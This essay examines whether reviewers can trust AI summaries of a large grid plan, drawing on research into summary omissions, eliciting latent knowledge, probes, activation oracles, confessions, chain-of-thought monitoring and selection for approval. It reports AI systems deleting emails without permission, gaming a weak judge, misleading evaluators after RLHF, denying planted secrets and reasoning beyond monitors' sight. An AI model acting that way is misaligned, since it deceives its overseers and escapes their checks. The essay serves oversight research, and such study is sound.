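Some of the broader claims the researchers counted are harmless. "The drug lowered blood pressure" and "the drug lowers blood pressure" will often lead a doctor to the same decision, and the researchers didn't check whether the broader claims were justified. Part of the exaggeration also comes from human authors. Of the 200 original abstracts, 54% already contained a broad conclusion. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) found that in some fields a model judged a paper's main result to be stronger when it read the abstract than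 when it read the discussion section.

A summary that leaves out the limits of a finding can seem fair and still mislead people reviewing a plan. Suppose a trial found that new switching schedules cut losses by 4% in one district during one mild winter. If the summary says only that "the new schedules cut losses by 4%," a council member would reasonably take the result to cover the whole region in any winter.

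The best-known figures on AI distortion come from news. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assess more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found that 45% of the answers had at least one significant problem, and 31% had a significant problem with sourcing, such as crediting a claim to the wrong outlet. According to MediaPost's *AI Assistants Provide Answers Full Of Errors, Study Says*, 20% contained invented or outdated details. ASIS International reports that the share of answers about BBC news with significant problems fell from 51% in a BBC study earlier that year to 37% in this one.

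We shouldn't read 45% as the error rate for summarizing a document, because the assistants were answering questions and had to find the articles themselves. A wrong attribution is serious for a broadcaster, but it often wouldn't change what a reader decides.

*When Summaries Distort Decisions* comes closest to testing the kind of faithfulness that matters for review, because it measures how often summaries change decisions. GPT-5.4-mini summarized 300 quarterly company filings at about 4% of their length. Two other language models then judged each company bearish, neutral or bullish, once from the filing and once from the summary. The verdict changed in 31.5% of cases. Some of these changes are noise, because the verdict also changed in 7.0% of cases when the models reread the same filing.

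The summaries kept the headline results but dropped much of the context needed to interpret them. Caveats, comparisons and offsetting facts made up 25% of the facts in the filings but only 9% of those in the summaries. When the researchers restored the missing context to summaries that had changed a verdict, 37% of the verdicts returned to the original, compared with 16% to 19% when they added the same number of routine or random facts instead. Asking the model to keep each point with its caveats when it first wrote the summaries reduced the share of changed verdicts from 31.5% to 21.2%, without making the summaries longer.

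The decision makers here were small language models, and nobody knows whether their verdicts on the full filings were right. An experienced investor might notice that a summary had no caveats and look for them. But if a summary of the grid plan changed even one verdict in ten, the authority would have good reason to worry.

### Summaries of summaries

A planner that describes 10,000 changes in detail might produce more text than any model can read at once. The usual solution is recursive summarization. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI (2021) applied it to whole novels. The books averaged over 100,000 words, but the version of GPT-3 they used could read only about 1,500 words at a time. They split each book into pieces, had the model summarize each piece, then joined the summaries and had the model summarize those, repeating until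 one summary was left.

The researchers were interested in this method as a way for people to supervise work they can't check directly. A person can judge whether a short summary fits the text it was made from without having read the book. Getting feedback on whole books would have cost more than 50 times as much per example.

The results were poor by today's standards. People who had read the books gave 6 out of 7 to a little over 5% of the best model's summaries, and on average rated the model's summaries well below human ones. Some errors came from splitting the books. In *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the heroine's hand for a dance, but the model saw only that passage and reported a proposal of marriage. Wu and colleagues also point out that a theme such as growing resentment may consist of small details in many chapters, each too minor to appear in its chapter's summary. Summaries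 would leave out the cent of appliance wear in each of the 10,000 grid changes for the same reason.

If each level shortens the text tenfold, it takes four levels to get from 10,000 pages to one. Suppose each level keeps a deciding detail with probability 0.9. The detail then reaches the top page with probability

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.66

If the verdict depends on three such details, all three reach the top only about 28% of the time. For a single detail to have a 90% chance of reaching the top, each level would have to keep it more than 97% of the time.

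This assumes that the outcome at each level is independent of the others, which is too simple. We can compare it with data from AI agents that fill their context windows during long tasks and have to continue from their own summaries. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, gave agents a programming task with three rules against cheating: don't copy the original program, don't use the internet, and write something original. On average, 0.92 of the three rules were missing from the first summary, 1.93 from the tenth and 2.65 from the thirtieth.

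About 36% of the rules remained after ten summaries, whereas losing 31% at every step would have left under 3%. Loss compounds, but more slowly than a constant rate would predict. Part of the reason is probably that models differ so much. Claude Opus 4.6 dropped 0.51 rules per summary and GPT-5.3-Codex dropped 2.73, so the average combines some agents that kept nearly everything with others that lost it all at once.

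How much a summary loses also depends on the kind of information. *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026) found that most models kept 92% to 100% of the values they had computed after every rewrite of their working notes. In real coding sessions, Salle and colleagues found that summaries lost 6% of users' instructions about what to build, but 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. *Lost Before Translation* (2026) passed information through a chain of 100 AI retellings and found that expressions of uncertainty disappeared quickly. Asking for a version for a human reader at the end didn't restore any of the lost information.

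In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to suggest emails to delete but to do nothing until told. In 100 sessions, it never deleted an email before it summarized its work. Afterwards, it deleted emails without permission in 30 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had omitted the instruction to wait. A summary of a grid plan could lose conditions in the same way, shortening "run these lines at full load, except below minus ten degrees" to "run these lines at full load".

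A summary written only from an earlier summary can't recover what the earlier one dropped (*Context Compaction Theory*, 2026), so most remedies go back to the original. In *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization*, Ou and Lapata (2025) found that merging summaries can amplify invented facts, and that supplying relevant source passages during merging gave better results on legal documents and stories. In *What to Keep, What to Forget*, Colaco and Lahjouji (2026) surveyed ways to reduce what a model has to remember and concluded that, for the same amount of memory, systems that can look up what they discarded do better than systems that can't. When Wang and colleagues kept users' restrictions on a separate list and added it to each new summary, over 90% of the restrictions survived, compared with 17% on average with ordinary summaries. The authority could also ask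 for a list of the conditions its approval depends on, copied word for word at every level.

Recursion also matters less than it did in 2021, because several of the models that Salle and colleagues tested can take in about a million tokens, or roughly 750,000 words. The grid plan would still need several passes, since its 10,000 pages contain about five million words. Models that can take in a whole book don't necessarily summarize it well. *Large Language Models and Book Summarization* (2026) compared summaries that GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote from the full text of famous books with summaries they wrote from memory. The full text usually helped, but for *Hamlet*, *Ulysses* and a few others, the summaries from memory were often better.

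### Would people do better?

The authority could have its own staff write the summary, so AI summaries should be compared with human ones. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) compared human summaries of news, science, talks and European legislation with those of five models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Readers who didn't know which was which ranked the human summary higher in 66% to 90% of the pairings, depending on the model. The human summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher on a five-point scale for informativeness and faithfulness. GPT-5.4 and Claude scored higher on coherence, so a council member who judged by how smoothly a page read would tend to pick the less faithful summary.

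The gap is narrower in hospitals. In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* (Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues, 2026), eight clinicians compared 292 pairs of summaries at a Dutch hospital without knowing which ones GPT-4o wrote. The total scores didn't differ. GPT-4o was about as correct as the doctors and more concise, but less complete. Both reviewers of a pair trusted the doctor's summary in 95.5% of cases and GPT-4o's in 85.3%. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and in ordinary use a doctor would edit its draft, so the difference in practice may now be small.

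In *Evaluating the Role of Large Language Models in Legal Practice in India* (2025), the human summaries came last. Reviewers complained that they were too brief and left out evidence, and some mistook them for AI work. The paper suggests that the lawyer may have written less because it was only an exercise, which seems plausible. A tired official who has to describe 10,000 changes on a short deadline might also write too little. The human summaries that win these comparisons were probably written by people who had enough time.

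### Consequences that nobody has written down

Nearly all these scores depend on a text that contains the right answers. A plan's text contains its 10,000 changes and perhaps the planner's reasons for them. A checker can look up the summary's claim that the plan moves the maintenance of forty substations to May, but for a claim that outages will fall by a third, the plan contains only the planner's own forecast to check against.

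Hospital summaries have a milder version of this problem. *Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization* (2026) split doctors' discharge summaries into 33,522 facts and could trace only 18.8% of them to earlier notes. The rest weren't necessarily wrong, since doctors talk to patients, make decisions on the last day and draw conclusions that nobody had recorded. A model working only from the notes can't reproduce those facts, so a difference between its summary and the doctor's doesn't show whether the model overlooked something or never had the information.

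The authority could get a rough measure by giving the planner a grid plan from fifteen years ago, having it write a page on the likely consequences, and comparing the page with what auditors and residents later reported. The planner would have to be unfamiliar with the outcome, or it might write from memory, as the models did with *Hamlet*. Old plans by human engineers are also simpler than the one under review, so a planner that predicts their effects well might still be bad at predicting the effects of its own plans.

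The best remedy for omissions is to list the facts and then look for each one in the summary. For the new plan, this requires a list of its consequences. The engineers can list some of these from experience and simulation, but any that only the planner has worked out would have to come from the planner.

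## Can a planner be made to report what it knows?

The engineers could ask the planner which consequences they have missed. They would then have to decide whether to believe the answer, which is hard when the question is about things they can't work out themselves. Latent knowledge is whatever an AI system represents internally about a situation, whether or not the system reports it. The best-known account of how to elicit it is *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), from the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, which explains the problem with a story about a diamond.

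An AI system controls the machinery in a vault that protects a diamond from thieves. For each possible sequence of actions, it predicts what the vault's camera will show, and it carries out the sequence whose predicted video people like best. People can follow some of the sequences, but many are too complicated. One of the complicated ones might let a thief swap the diamond for a fake, or put a picture of the diamond in front of the lens. The predicted video would look perfect, so people would rate it highly.

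To predict that video correctly, the system's calculations have to account for the fake, so it seems fair to say the system knows the diamond is gone. Christiano and colleagues therefore want to add a "reporter" that can use those internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People could then reject the bad sequence without understanding how the theft works.

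Plan review has the same structure. The grid planner predicts a plan's consequences, the summary reports them, and the bills and outage hours that the authority monitors correspond to the video. The authority can train the planner to report well by grading its answers, but only on questions the engineers can answer themselves.

### Two reporters with the same marks

This training could produce what Christiano and colleagues call a direct translator, a reporter that puts what the planner knows into words people understand. It could also produce a human simulator, which reports what a person would conclude from the visible evidence. If the authority asks of each change, "Will this damage any transformers?", a human simulator would answer no whenever the visible evidence would convince a person that the change is safe, even if the planner knows it will cause damage.

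| Change in the plan | What the planner predicts | What the engineers would conclude | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs a transformer at twice its rated load | Damage | Damage | Yes | Yes |
| Moves an inspection from May to June | No damage | No damage | No | No |
| Raises and lowers the load in a rhythm that slowly cracks insulation, which no engineer has noticed before | Damage | No damage | Yes | No |
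| Runs a line hot, but in weather that cools it better than the engineers realise | No damage | Damage | No | Yes |

The engineers can mark answers about the overloaded transformer and the inspection, and both reporters get those right. If the authority trains on 1,000 such answers, each reporter scores 1,000, which gives no reason to expect training to produce one rather than the other. Marking errors favor the human simulator. If the engineers wrongly mark 20 of the 1,000, the human simulator makes the same 20 mistakes and still scores 1,000, while the direct translator scores 980.

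The reporters give different answers about the load rhythm, which is where the authority most needs an accurate answer. A human simulator would leave the cracked insulation out of the summary, and nobody would notice until transformers began to fail.

A direct translator would also avoid the problem of missing concepts. The engineers don't need a word for the load rhythm to understand the answer "yes, this will damage transformers". They would probably want to know why, but they could reject the change or test it without an explanation.

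A planner could report only what it has worked out. One that predicts only cost and outages may never have calculated whether noise from a substation will keep villagers awake. Christiano and colleagues also limit their claim to clear cases, in which the question is about something concrete that people understand and the system uses the answer to make its predictions.

### Ways to favour the translator

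Christiano and colleagues looked for a better training method by playing a game in which a builder proposes a method and a breaker tries to describe a plausible situation where it would still produce a human simulator. They drop a method as soon as the breaker succeeds. This standard is strict because a counterexample shows only that the method could fail.

Penalising complicated reporters seems to favour a translator over a human simulator only while the planner is fairly simple. A translator needs a sort of dictionary from the planner's concepts to ours, and the dictionary gets longer as the planner's picture of the world gets more detailed. If the planner represents the world as atoms, even "How many people are in the room?" takes a long translation. A human simulator has to contain a model of how people think about the whole subject, but that model stays the same size, so for a large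 enough planner the simulator is the simpler of the two.

Penalizing slow reporters relies on a similar hope, that looking up an answer should take less time than reasoning it out as a person would. But looking things up in an enormous planner can be slow, and imitating people may be quick on the training questions, since those are ones people can answer. Christiano and colleagues found this idea more promising than the penalty on complexity, and they couldn't rule out that a clever choice of training questions would make it work.

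Another proposal was to penalise reporters that rely on the last things the system calculates. The system calculates the video after it has worked out where the diamond is, so the penalty would fall on a reporter that needs the video. The counterexample is a thief who tampers with the camera first and decides later whether to steal anything. After the tampering, it is already certain that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not yet certain that it is. A reporter could finish early by answering "safe" as soon as it finds that the diamond will be safe *or* that people will think so. Training could produce such a reporter if this shortcut ever saved time during training.

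Trainers could also penalise reporters that work with many planners, because a translator works only with the planner whose concepts it translates, while a human simulator needs only the video and would work with almost any planner. But a simulator could avoid the penalty by checking for its own planner and giving nonsense answers for all others. This check would add little complexity if the planner is simple to describe.

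On the grid, a consistency check could compare two substations that get the same load rhythm. Suppose an inspector happens to have photographed the cracks at only one of them. A reporter that predicts damage only at that substation fails the check. This would catch a careless simulator, and I expect any sensible authority would try it.

 

Consistency checks can fail if a reporter learns to look consistent under whatever checks people can apply. Christiano and colleagues suspect that some false but consistent story always exists, because otherwise the checks alone would be enough to determine the truth. They admit that their argument is "very far from watertight".

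### Better-informed markers

The authority could instead improve the marking to cover cases where appearances mislead. In the vault, a trusted person could operate the machinery and try to fool a colleague who watches the video. The operator, who knows what they did, then marks the reporter's answers. If the camera software has 100 weaknesses and the operator uses number 9, a colleague who thinks only of numbers 12, 17 and 90 will see nothing wrong, so a reporter that imitates the colleague will lose marks.

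For the grid, old plans whose harms surprised everyone could play the same role, with the auditors' later findings as the right answers.

This improves the reporter but doesn't guarantee that it is a translator. Training could produce a reporter that imitates a more thorough person, who checks all 100 weaknesses or writes fifteen years after the plan. That would be a big improvement, and perhaps all the authority needs for most grid plans, but the reporter would still miss any harm that depends on something people haven't discovered.

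AI systems could help people discover more, and Christiano and colleagues count debate between AI systems among the possible methods. They assume for the sake of argument that such helpers are honest and work well, but object that training a network to predict something may take far less computing power than getting people to understand it. They compare a program that predicts how a protein folds with one that can also explain why. If explanations take more computing power than predictions, the planner will know things that its reviewers can't learn with the same amount of computing power, and a reporter that imitates the best-informed reviewers will omit them.

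The most ambitious version is to search for whatever picture of the world would let people make the best predictions, and have them adopt it. But that picture might not include familiar things like diamonds, so people who adopted it could predict the video without being able to say whether the diamond was there.

The Alignment Research Center later held a contest for new ideas. Its *ELK prize results* describes a proposal that uses two situations with identical footage, one where the diamond is safe and one where a thief has taken it. A human simulator gives the same answers in both, so trainers could reward reporters whose answers differ. But a reporter could earn that reward without being honest by changing some unimportant detail of its answer whenever the diamond is missing.

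Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes later work that looks for unusual causes behind the system's prediction to tell whether a diamond is really safe or only appears to be. This wouldn't need a translator. But a superhuman plan is likely to be unusual in many harmless ways, so the authority could get a lot of false alarms when reviewing plans.

Christiano estimated a chance of perhaps 50% that some method works even in the worst case. *Core assumptions of ELK* argues that any solution depends on people and the system sharing some concepts, such as "diamond", since otherwise there may be no meaningful difference between translating and simulating. The authority is in a fairly good position here because its planner has to predict power failures and costs, so it probably represents something close to what engineers mean by those words. We can be less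 confident that it shares our concepts of "fair" or "a pleasant place to live".

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes training a model under evaluators of varying quality and telling it each time how good the evaluator is. After training, people would ask it to answer as if for an ideal evaluator, one better than any it met in training. This is meant to make the model draw on knowledge that no real evaluator could check. That may work, but the model may instead have learned to treat an ideal evaluator as a very careful human.

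### Secrets that researchers planted

Researchers can't yet test these ideas on a planner that knows much more than its reviewers, but they can train a model to know something and deny it, then see whether someone else can discover what it knows.

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained three families of models to use a piece of knowledge while denying that they had it. One family wrote replies that fitted a female user but denied knowing the user's gender when asked. The researchers then gave another language model various tools and had it guess the secret. The tools that worked best in all settings involved writing the first few words of the secret-keeping model's reply and letting that model finish it. A model that has learned to refuse a question may not have learned to refuse to complete a sentence, so this simple method is worth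 trying on any planner.

But someone planted these secrets on purpose, and each was easy to put into words. An auditor who finds a user's gender will recognise it, but might not recognise the load rhythm in the planner's answer even when looking for it.

Censored models are a more natural test, because their developers had their own reasons for making them withhold things. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026), asking the same model whether its answer was truthful worked well for detecting lies. Extra training in honesty improved detection a little for one Qwen model but not for a larger one. The authority should probably ask its planner, "Was anything in that summary untrue or misleading?" before trying anything more elaborate. But a planner whose training made it a human simulator would presumably answer as a human would.

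### Looking inside the planner

The authority could also examine the planner's internal numbers instead of its answers. A probe is a small formula that turns those numbers into a score for something like "this statement is true". Researchers scored concepts inside AlphaZero in a similar way. The censored-model study found that probes were a fast alternative, requiring little compute, to lie detectors that need long written answers.

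A model's internal activations sometimes contain information that its words don't. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites work by Yuan and colleagues in which a simple probe could predict whether a model's answer was correct, while the model's stated confidence was almost uninformative. The authority could mark each forecast on the page with a probe's estimate of its reliability.

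Probes also face the problem of the two reporters. A probe trained on statements engineers can check might learn to detect truth or to detect what engineers would believe, and it would score the same on those statements either way. In 2022, Burns and colleagues tried to avoid this by searching, without human labels, for directions in a model's activations that track truth. This keeps engineers' mistakes out of the training, but the direction the method finds might still represent something that usually goes along with truth.

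A probe answers one question, but Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to take another model's internal numbers as input and answer any question about them in ordinary words. These oracles matched or beat the best earlier methods at tasks such as uncovering what a model was hiding, including on kinds of material they hadn't been trained on. A reviewer of the grid plan could ask an oracle whether the planner expects any transformers to fail.

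Later work has found several problems with the oracles:

- *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that an oracle may use the numbers to reconstruct the text the model was reading, then answer from the text. It can then look as good as an oracle that reads what the model knows.
- *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) found that oracles can develop blind spots for particular concepts, even when the concept is present in the numbers.
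- In tests of one set of oracles on safety tasks, about half of the free-text answers were too generic to check, according to *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*.

An oracle that reconstructs the text has the same problem as the human simulator. If it answers from the grid plan, it will tell the authority what any good reader of the plan would conclude, even if the planner knows more.

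The wording of a question can affect the answer. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model built to behave as if it knows when someone is testing it, without mentioning this. The paper asks an oracle whether the model believes it is "in evaluation or in deployment", then asks again with the two options swapped, because an oracle may favour whichever comes last. It repeats this at three depths in the network. Asking this carefully about each of 10,000 changes would be slow for people but easy to automate.

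### Rewarding admissions

OpenAI has tried making honesty the easiest way to earn a reward. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu et al., 2026) describes training a model to follow its answer with a "confession", a list of what it was supposed to do and whether it did it. The training scores the confession only for honesty, so admitting to cheating doesn't reduce whatever reward the model got for it.

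In one experiment, the model had to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The AI judge that scored the letters was bad at counting. The model learned to put "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence whatever its real length, and the judge got worse at spotting broken instructions as training went on. The same judge also scored the model's confessions, but its accuracy there rose to nearly 100%, because it could easily confirm that one named sentence was too long even though it struggled to count the words in every sentence.

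The argument depends on how often the judge accepts a lie. If it accepts a false denial half the time, an honest admission is better for the planner only if the judge confirms it more than half the time. In the tests on medical notes, the most sensitive AI judge caught only 37% of the notes with missing facts, so a planner that falsely said "I left nothing out" might get away with it 63% of the time. Admitting the omission would still be the better choice if the judge confirmed 90% of honest admissions. For the load rhythm, though, the judge would nearly always accept the denial, because it has no sign that there is anything to find. It might also doubt an admission, because it can't work out why the rhythm would do any harm. Denying is then the better choice for the planner, unless someone tests the rhythm on real transformers.

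Barak and colleagues found that training made models more likely to admit bad behaviour, although this varied between tests. Results seemed to get worse on one test, which checks whether a model deliberately does badly. Most of those cases were borderline, with the model admitting to wrong answers but not to its reason for giving them. Models were also more likely to give a false confession when they were confused than when they misbehaved on purpose. This is encouraging for detecting deception but less so for catching ordinary mistakes, which a grid plan will also contain.

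Lee, Chen and Korbak (2026), in *Training agents to self-report misbehavior*, trained agents to call a reporting tool whenever they secretly misbehaved. For GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, the share of attacks that succeeded undetected fell from 56% to 6%. The researchers trained the agents on misbehaviour they had instructed, but the agents also reported misbehaviour that nobody had asked for. Across 15 kinds of situation that weren't in the training, self-reporting worked better than having a similarly capable model monitor the agent.

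Both methods mostly cover what the model did, such as breaking a rule or faking a result. A planner that followed every instruction and recorded everything it was asked to would have nothing to confess, even if its plan would crack a thousand transformers. Barak and colleagues accept that a model may confess honestly to what people ask about and still not mention what they didn't think to ask. The authority could partly fix this by instructing the planner to "report every consequence that we would want to know", but a judge would then have to decide whether it had. Training that rewards reports for pleasing reviewers would push the planner to leave out unwelcome consequences.

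### Reading the planner's reasoning

Most leading AI models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The authority could read this instead of a summary, or have another AI system read it. If the planner wrote "this rhythm will crack the insulation, but the bills will look good", the authority would not need a probe to find that out.

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that when models write out their reasoning, reading it can catch misbehaviour far better than looking only at actions and final answers. *Monitoring monitorability* argues that the reasoning doesn't have to be a complete record of how the model reached its decision, as long as a reader can use it to predict the things that matter, such as whether the model will cause harm. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by researchers from across the industry, recommends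 using the method but warns that it might be fragile.

By late 2026 there was good evidence that models were becoming harder to monitor. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests leading models before their release, reports that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the technical paper behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some are weakening faster than they had expected. Models increasingly solve hard problems without writing any reasoning. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems with no written working that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, while earlier models could manage only problems that would take up to about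 6 minutes.

Ordinary progress seems to make models' written reasoning harder to monitor. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models which predict text better after their initial training can also do more reasoning without writing it down. Some changes to the design of the network have the same effect. Later stages of training can make models better at controlling what their written reasoning contains, whereas OpenAI's earlier work had found that models were surprisingly bad at this and got worse with more training. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects further evidence on the link between text prediction and unwritten reasoning, and asks all the leading companies to publish how much their models can do without written reasoning.

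Developers can also damage the record by accident. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists several ways this might happen, including penalising a model for what it writes in its reasoning and letting the reasoning leak into the text that graders see. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) shows that even a model that can't solve a problem without writing may not write what the reader needs. The paper distinguishes which steps a model took from why it gave its answer. For example, a planner could write out every load calculation and never mention why it preferred one schedule to another.

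Even if the planner wrote everything down, its reasoning about 10,000 changes could run to millions of words. The authority would need an AI system to read it and tell the council what it contained, which would be another summary. Searching the reasoning for signs of deliberate concealment is easier than summarizing it, because a few incriminating sentences are enough. But that search could miss a cent of wear on everyone's fridge, which may not appear in any sentence.

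The forum post *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's documentation for GPT-6 Astra, which says the model's reasoning contains less incriminating information about misbehaviour than that of earlier models. The post says OpenAI is investing in other methods but has no promising backup yet, and expects that within a year OpenAI will probably no longer be able to rely on written reasoning as it does now.

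## What happens when plans are chosen because their summaries win approval?

Questioning a planner about a plan doesn't explain why that plan reached the authority instead of another. Suppose the grid planner drafts two plans that are identical except for transformer inspections. One calls for inspecting every transformer each year, and the other every third year, which saves each household $15. The second plan's summary includes the saving but omits the slightly higher chance of a failure in the tenth year, because fifty other effects are larger. That makes its summary the better one, so it is chosen.

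Selection pressure causes this problem, even though nobody in the example wants worse transformers or hides anything. When a search or training process uses a score that favours some feature, it pushes toward plans with that feature. The planner may draft many plans and submit the one with the most attractive summary. Its developers may have rewarded it during training whenever reviewers approved. Or the authority may keep sending plans back until it likes one. Each process favours plans whose harms don't show in their summaries, and those harms are most likely to be diffuse.

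### Raising the bar

Suppose one plan in a hundred has a serious harm that its summary can't show. Give every plan a score for how good it looks on the page, its apparent merit. For harmless plans the scores follow a bell curve with mean 0 and spread (standard deviation) 1, so about two-thirds of them lie between −1 and 1. Harmful plans have the same spread but a mean of 2, because their costs are off the page. The authority approves every plan that clears a bar. Out of a million plans, it approves roughly these numbers:

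| Bar | Harmless plans approved | Harmful plans approved | Share harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 495,000 | 9,770 | 2% |
| 2 | 22,500 | 5,000 | 18% |
| 3 | 1,340 | 1,590 | 54% |
| 4 | 31 | 228 | 88% |

A stricter bar increases the share of approved plans that are harmful, even though it lets through fewer harmful plans in total. An authority willing to reject nearly everything therefore loses only time by being strict. But if the region needs a plan and the planner keeps drafting until one clears the bar, the chance of ending up with a harmful plan equals that share, which is almost nine in ten with a bar of 4.

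For a plan whose score is exactly *x*, the odds that it is harmful are

(1/99) × e^(2x − 2)

At a score of 1, the odds are 1 to 99, the same as the authority started with. Each additional point multiplies them by about 7.4. A reviewer who believed this model would become more suspicious as a summary became more impressive, as a sensible investor would if someone promised a risk-free 20% a year.

The result depends on the head start of 2. If harmful plans look as good as the others, 1% of the approved plans are harmful wherever the authority puts the bar. If reviewers see enough of the harm to give harmful plans a mean of −1, raising the bar from 0 to 2 lowers the harmful share from about 0.3% to 0.06%, as people would expect.

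Harmful plans can make up most of the approved plans even if they don't look better on average. If their scores have the same mean as the others' but twice the spread, perhaps because they use unfamiliar methods that look either brilliant or terrible, they still make up 88% of the plans that score above 4.

Harmful plans plausibly have a head start in winning approval when avoiding the harm costs money, since a plan that ignores the harm will look cheaper. A head start is less plausible when the harm comes from general sloppiness, because a planner that gets its load calculations wrong will probably produce plans with unattractive forecasts as well as hidden faults.

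### Selection also finds good plans

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a general version of this. They study sycophancy, in which a language model agrees with a user's false belief, but their formula covers any flaw. Suppose a system drafts *N* answers and submits the one with the highest score. For each possible answer, let *U* be the share of answers that score no higher, and let *g* be 1 if the answer has the flaw and 0 if it doesn't. Then

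change in how often the flaw appears = N × Cov(g, U^(N−1))

The covariance, Cov, is positive when flawed answers tend to have larger values of U^(N−1). With ten drafts, an answer that scores as well as or better than 90% of the others has U⁹ ≈ 0.39, while one in the middle has U⁹ ≈ 0.002. The covariance therefore depends mainly on how common the flaw is among the highest-scoring answers. Shapira and colleagues show that a few flawed answers with extremely high scores can cause strong training to make a flaw more common, even though weaker training made it rarer.

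The formula also implies that selection reduces hidden harms if the best-scoring plans have fewer of them than the rest. And selection can't create a flaw that the planner never produces. Defenders of training on approval can therefore fairly reply that reviewers mostly approve of good things, and that selection finds more of them.

How strong that reply is depends on how long the planner searches and how bad the hidden harm is. The next table keeps the head start of 2 but has the planner submit the best-looking of *N* drafts. The last two columns subtract the harm, assuming it reduces merit by 2 points in the first and 10 in the second.

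| Drafts | Chance that the winner is harmful | Average merit on the page | Real merit, harm costs 2 | Real merit, harm costs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.0 | 0.0 | −0.1 |
| 10 | 7% | 1.6 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 27% | 2.7 | 2.2 | 0.0 |
| 1,000 | 65% | 3.7 | 2.4 | −2.8 |
| 10,000 | 90% | 4.5 | 2.7 | −4.5 |

When the harm subtracts 2 points, more searching keeps improving the result, even once most of the winners are harmful. The authority gets somewhat less than the page indicates but still more than it would have without the search. When the harm subtracts 10, searching ten drafts helps, searching a hundred gains nothing, and searching a thousand is much worse than accepting the first draft. The page looks better at every step, so the authority would have no reason to stop.

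### Training on human approval

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran a well-known experiment on this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their judgments, and the first model is trained to give answers that the second scores highly. They trained two small models. One answered questions about long passages by picking one of two options and arguing for it. The other wrote programs and was rewarded for passing the two simplest tests, because that was roughly how people checked programs.

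Human evaluators then had three minutes to judge an answer, or ten minutes to judge a program. After training, they approved more of the models' work, but the work was barely more often correct. They also accepted many more of the wrong answers:

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
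| Questions, general chat preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, the two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The trained question-answering model gave more consistent arguments for its wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence. Some of the programs written by the trained coding model were wrong but passed every test the evaluators wrote. The programs were also harder to read, so the evaluators had to rely on tests. When Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for being correct, the models improved and misled people far less often.

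Later work has weakened this evidence. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the reward model for the question-answering task received the question, the two options and the argument, but not the passage. It could therefore reward an argument for sounding right but couldn't check whether it was correct. The model in training received only the start of each passage, which in 86% to 88% of cases wasn't enough to find the answer. In their rerun, the trained model gave the same letter almost every time.

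Chandna and colleagues then repeated one of the three experiments with full passages and a newer model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and this time the reward rose with it. When they hid the passages again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, although it no longer fell as the reward rose. They didn't repeat the part with human evaluators. They accept that training on human feedback can create incentives to mislead people, but they think the faulty set-up inflated the effect.

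They are probably right about ordinary training, where developers can show the judge the source material. But reviewing a superhuman plan is more like the faulty version than the repaired one. The authority reviewing the plan is like a judge that hasn't seen the passage, with a page of argument and some idea of what good plans usually sound like. The comparison is imperfect because Wen's model couldn't see the answer either, so honesty offered it little advantage, whereas a superhuman planner would often have the answer. Still, the rerun suggests that training on approval improves the work when the judge has enough information to tell a true argument from a persuasive one.

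### Shortcuts that went quiet

Many developers now use AI judges for part of this work. According to xAI's *Grok 4.20 model card* (2026), a language model judges how severe a model's undesirable behaviour is during training, and the company lowers the reward accordingly. A penalty like this can discourage only behaviour the judge recognises. If the model finds a way to do the same thing without the judge noticing, the penalty favours the unnoticed version.

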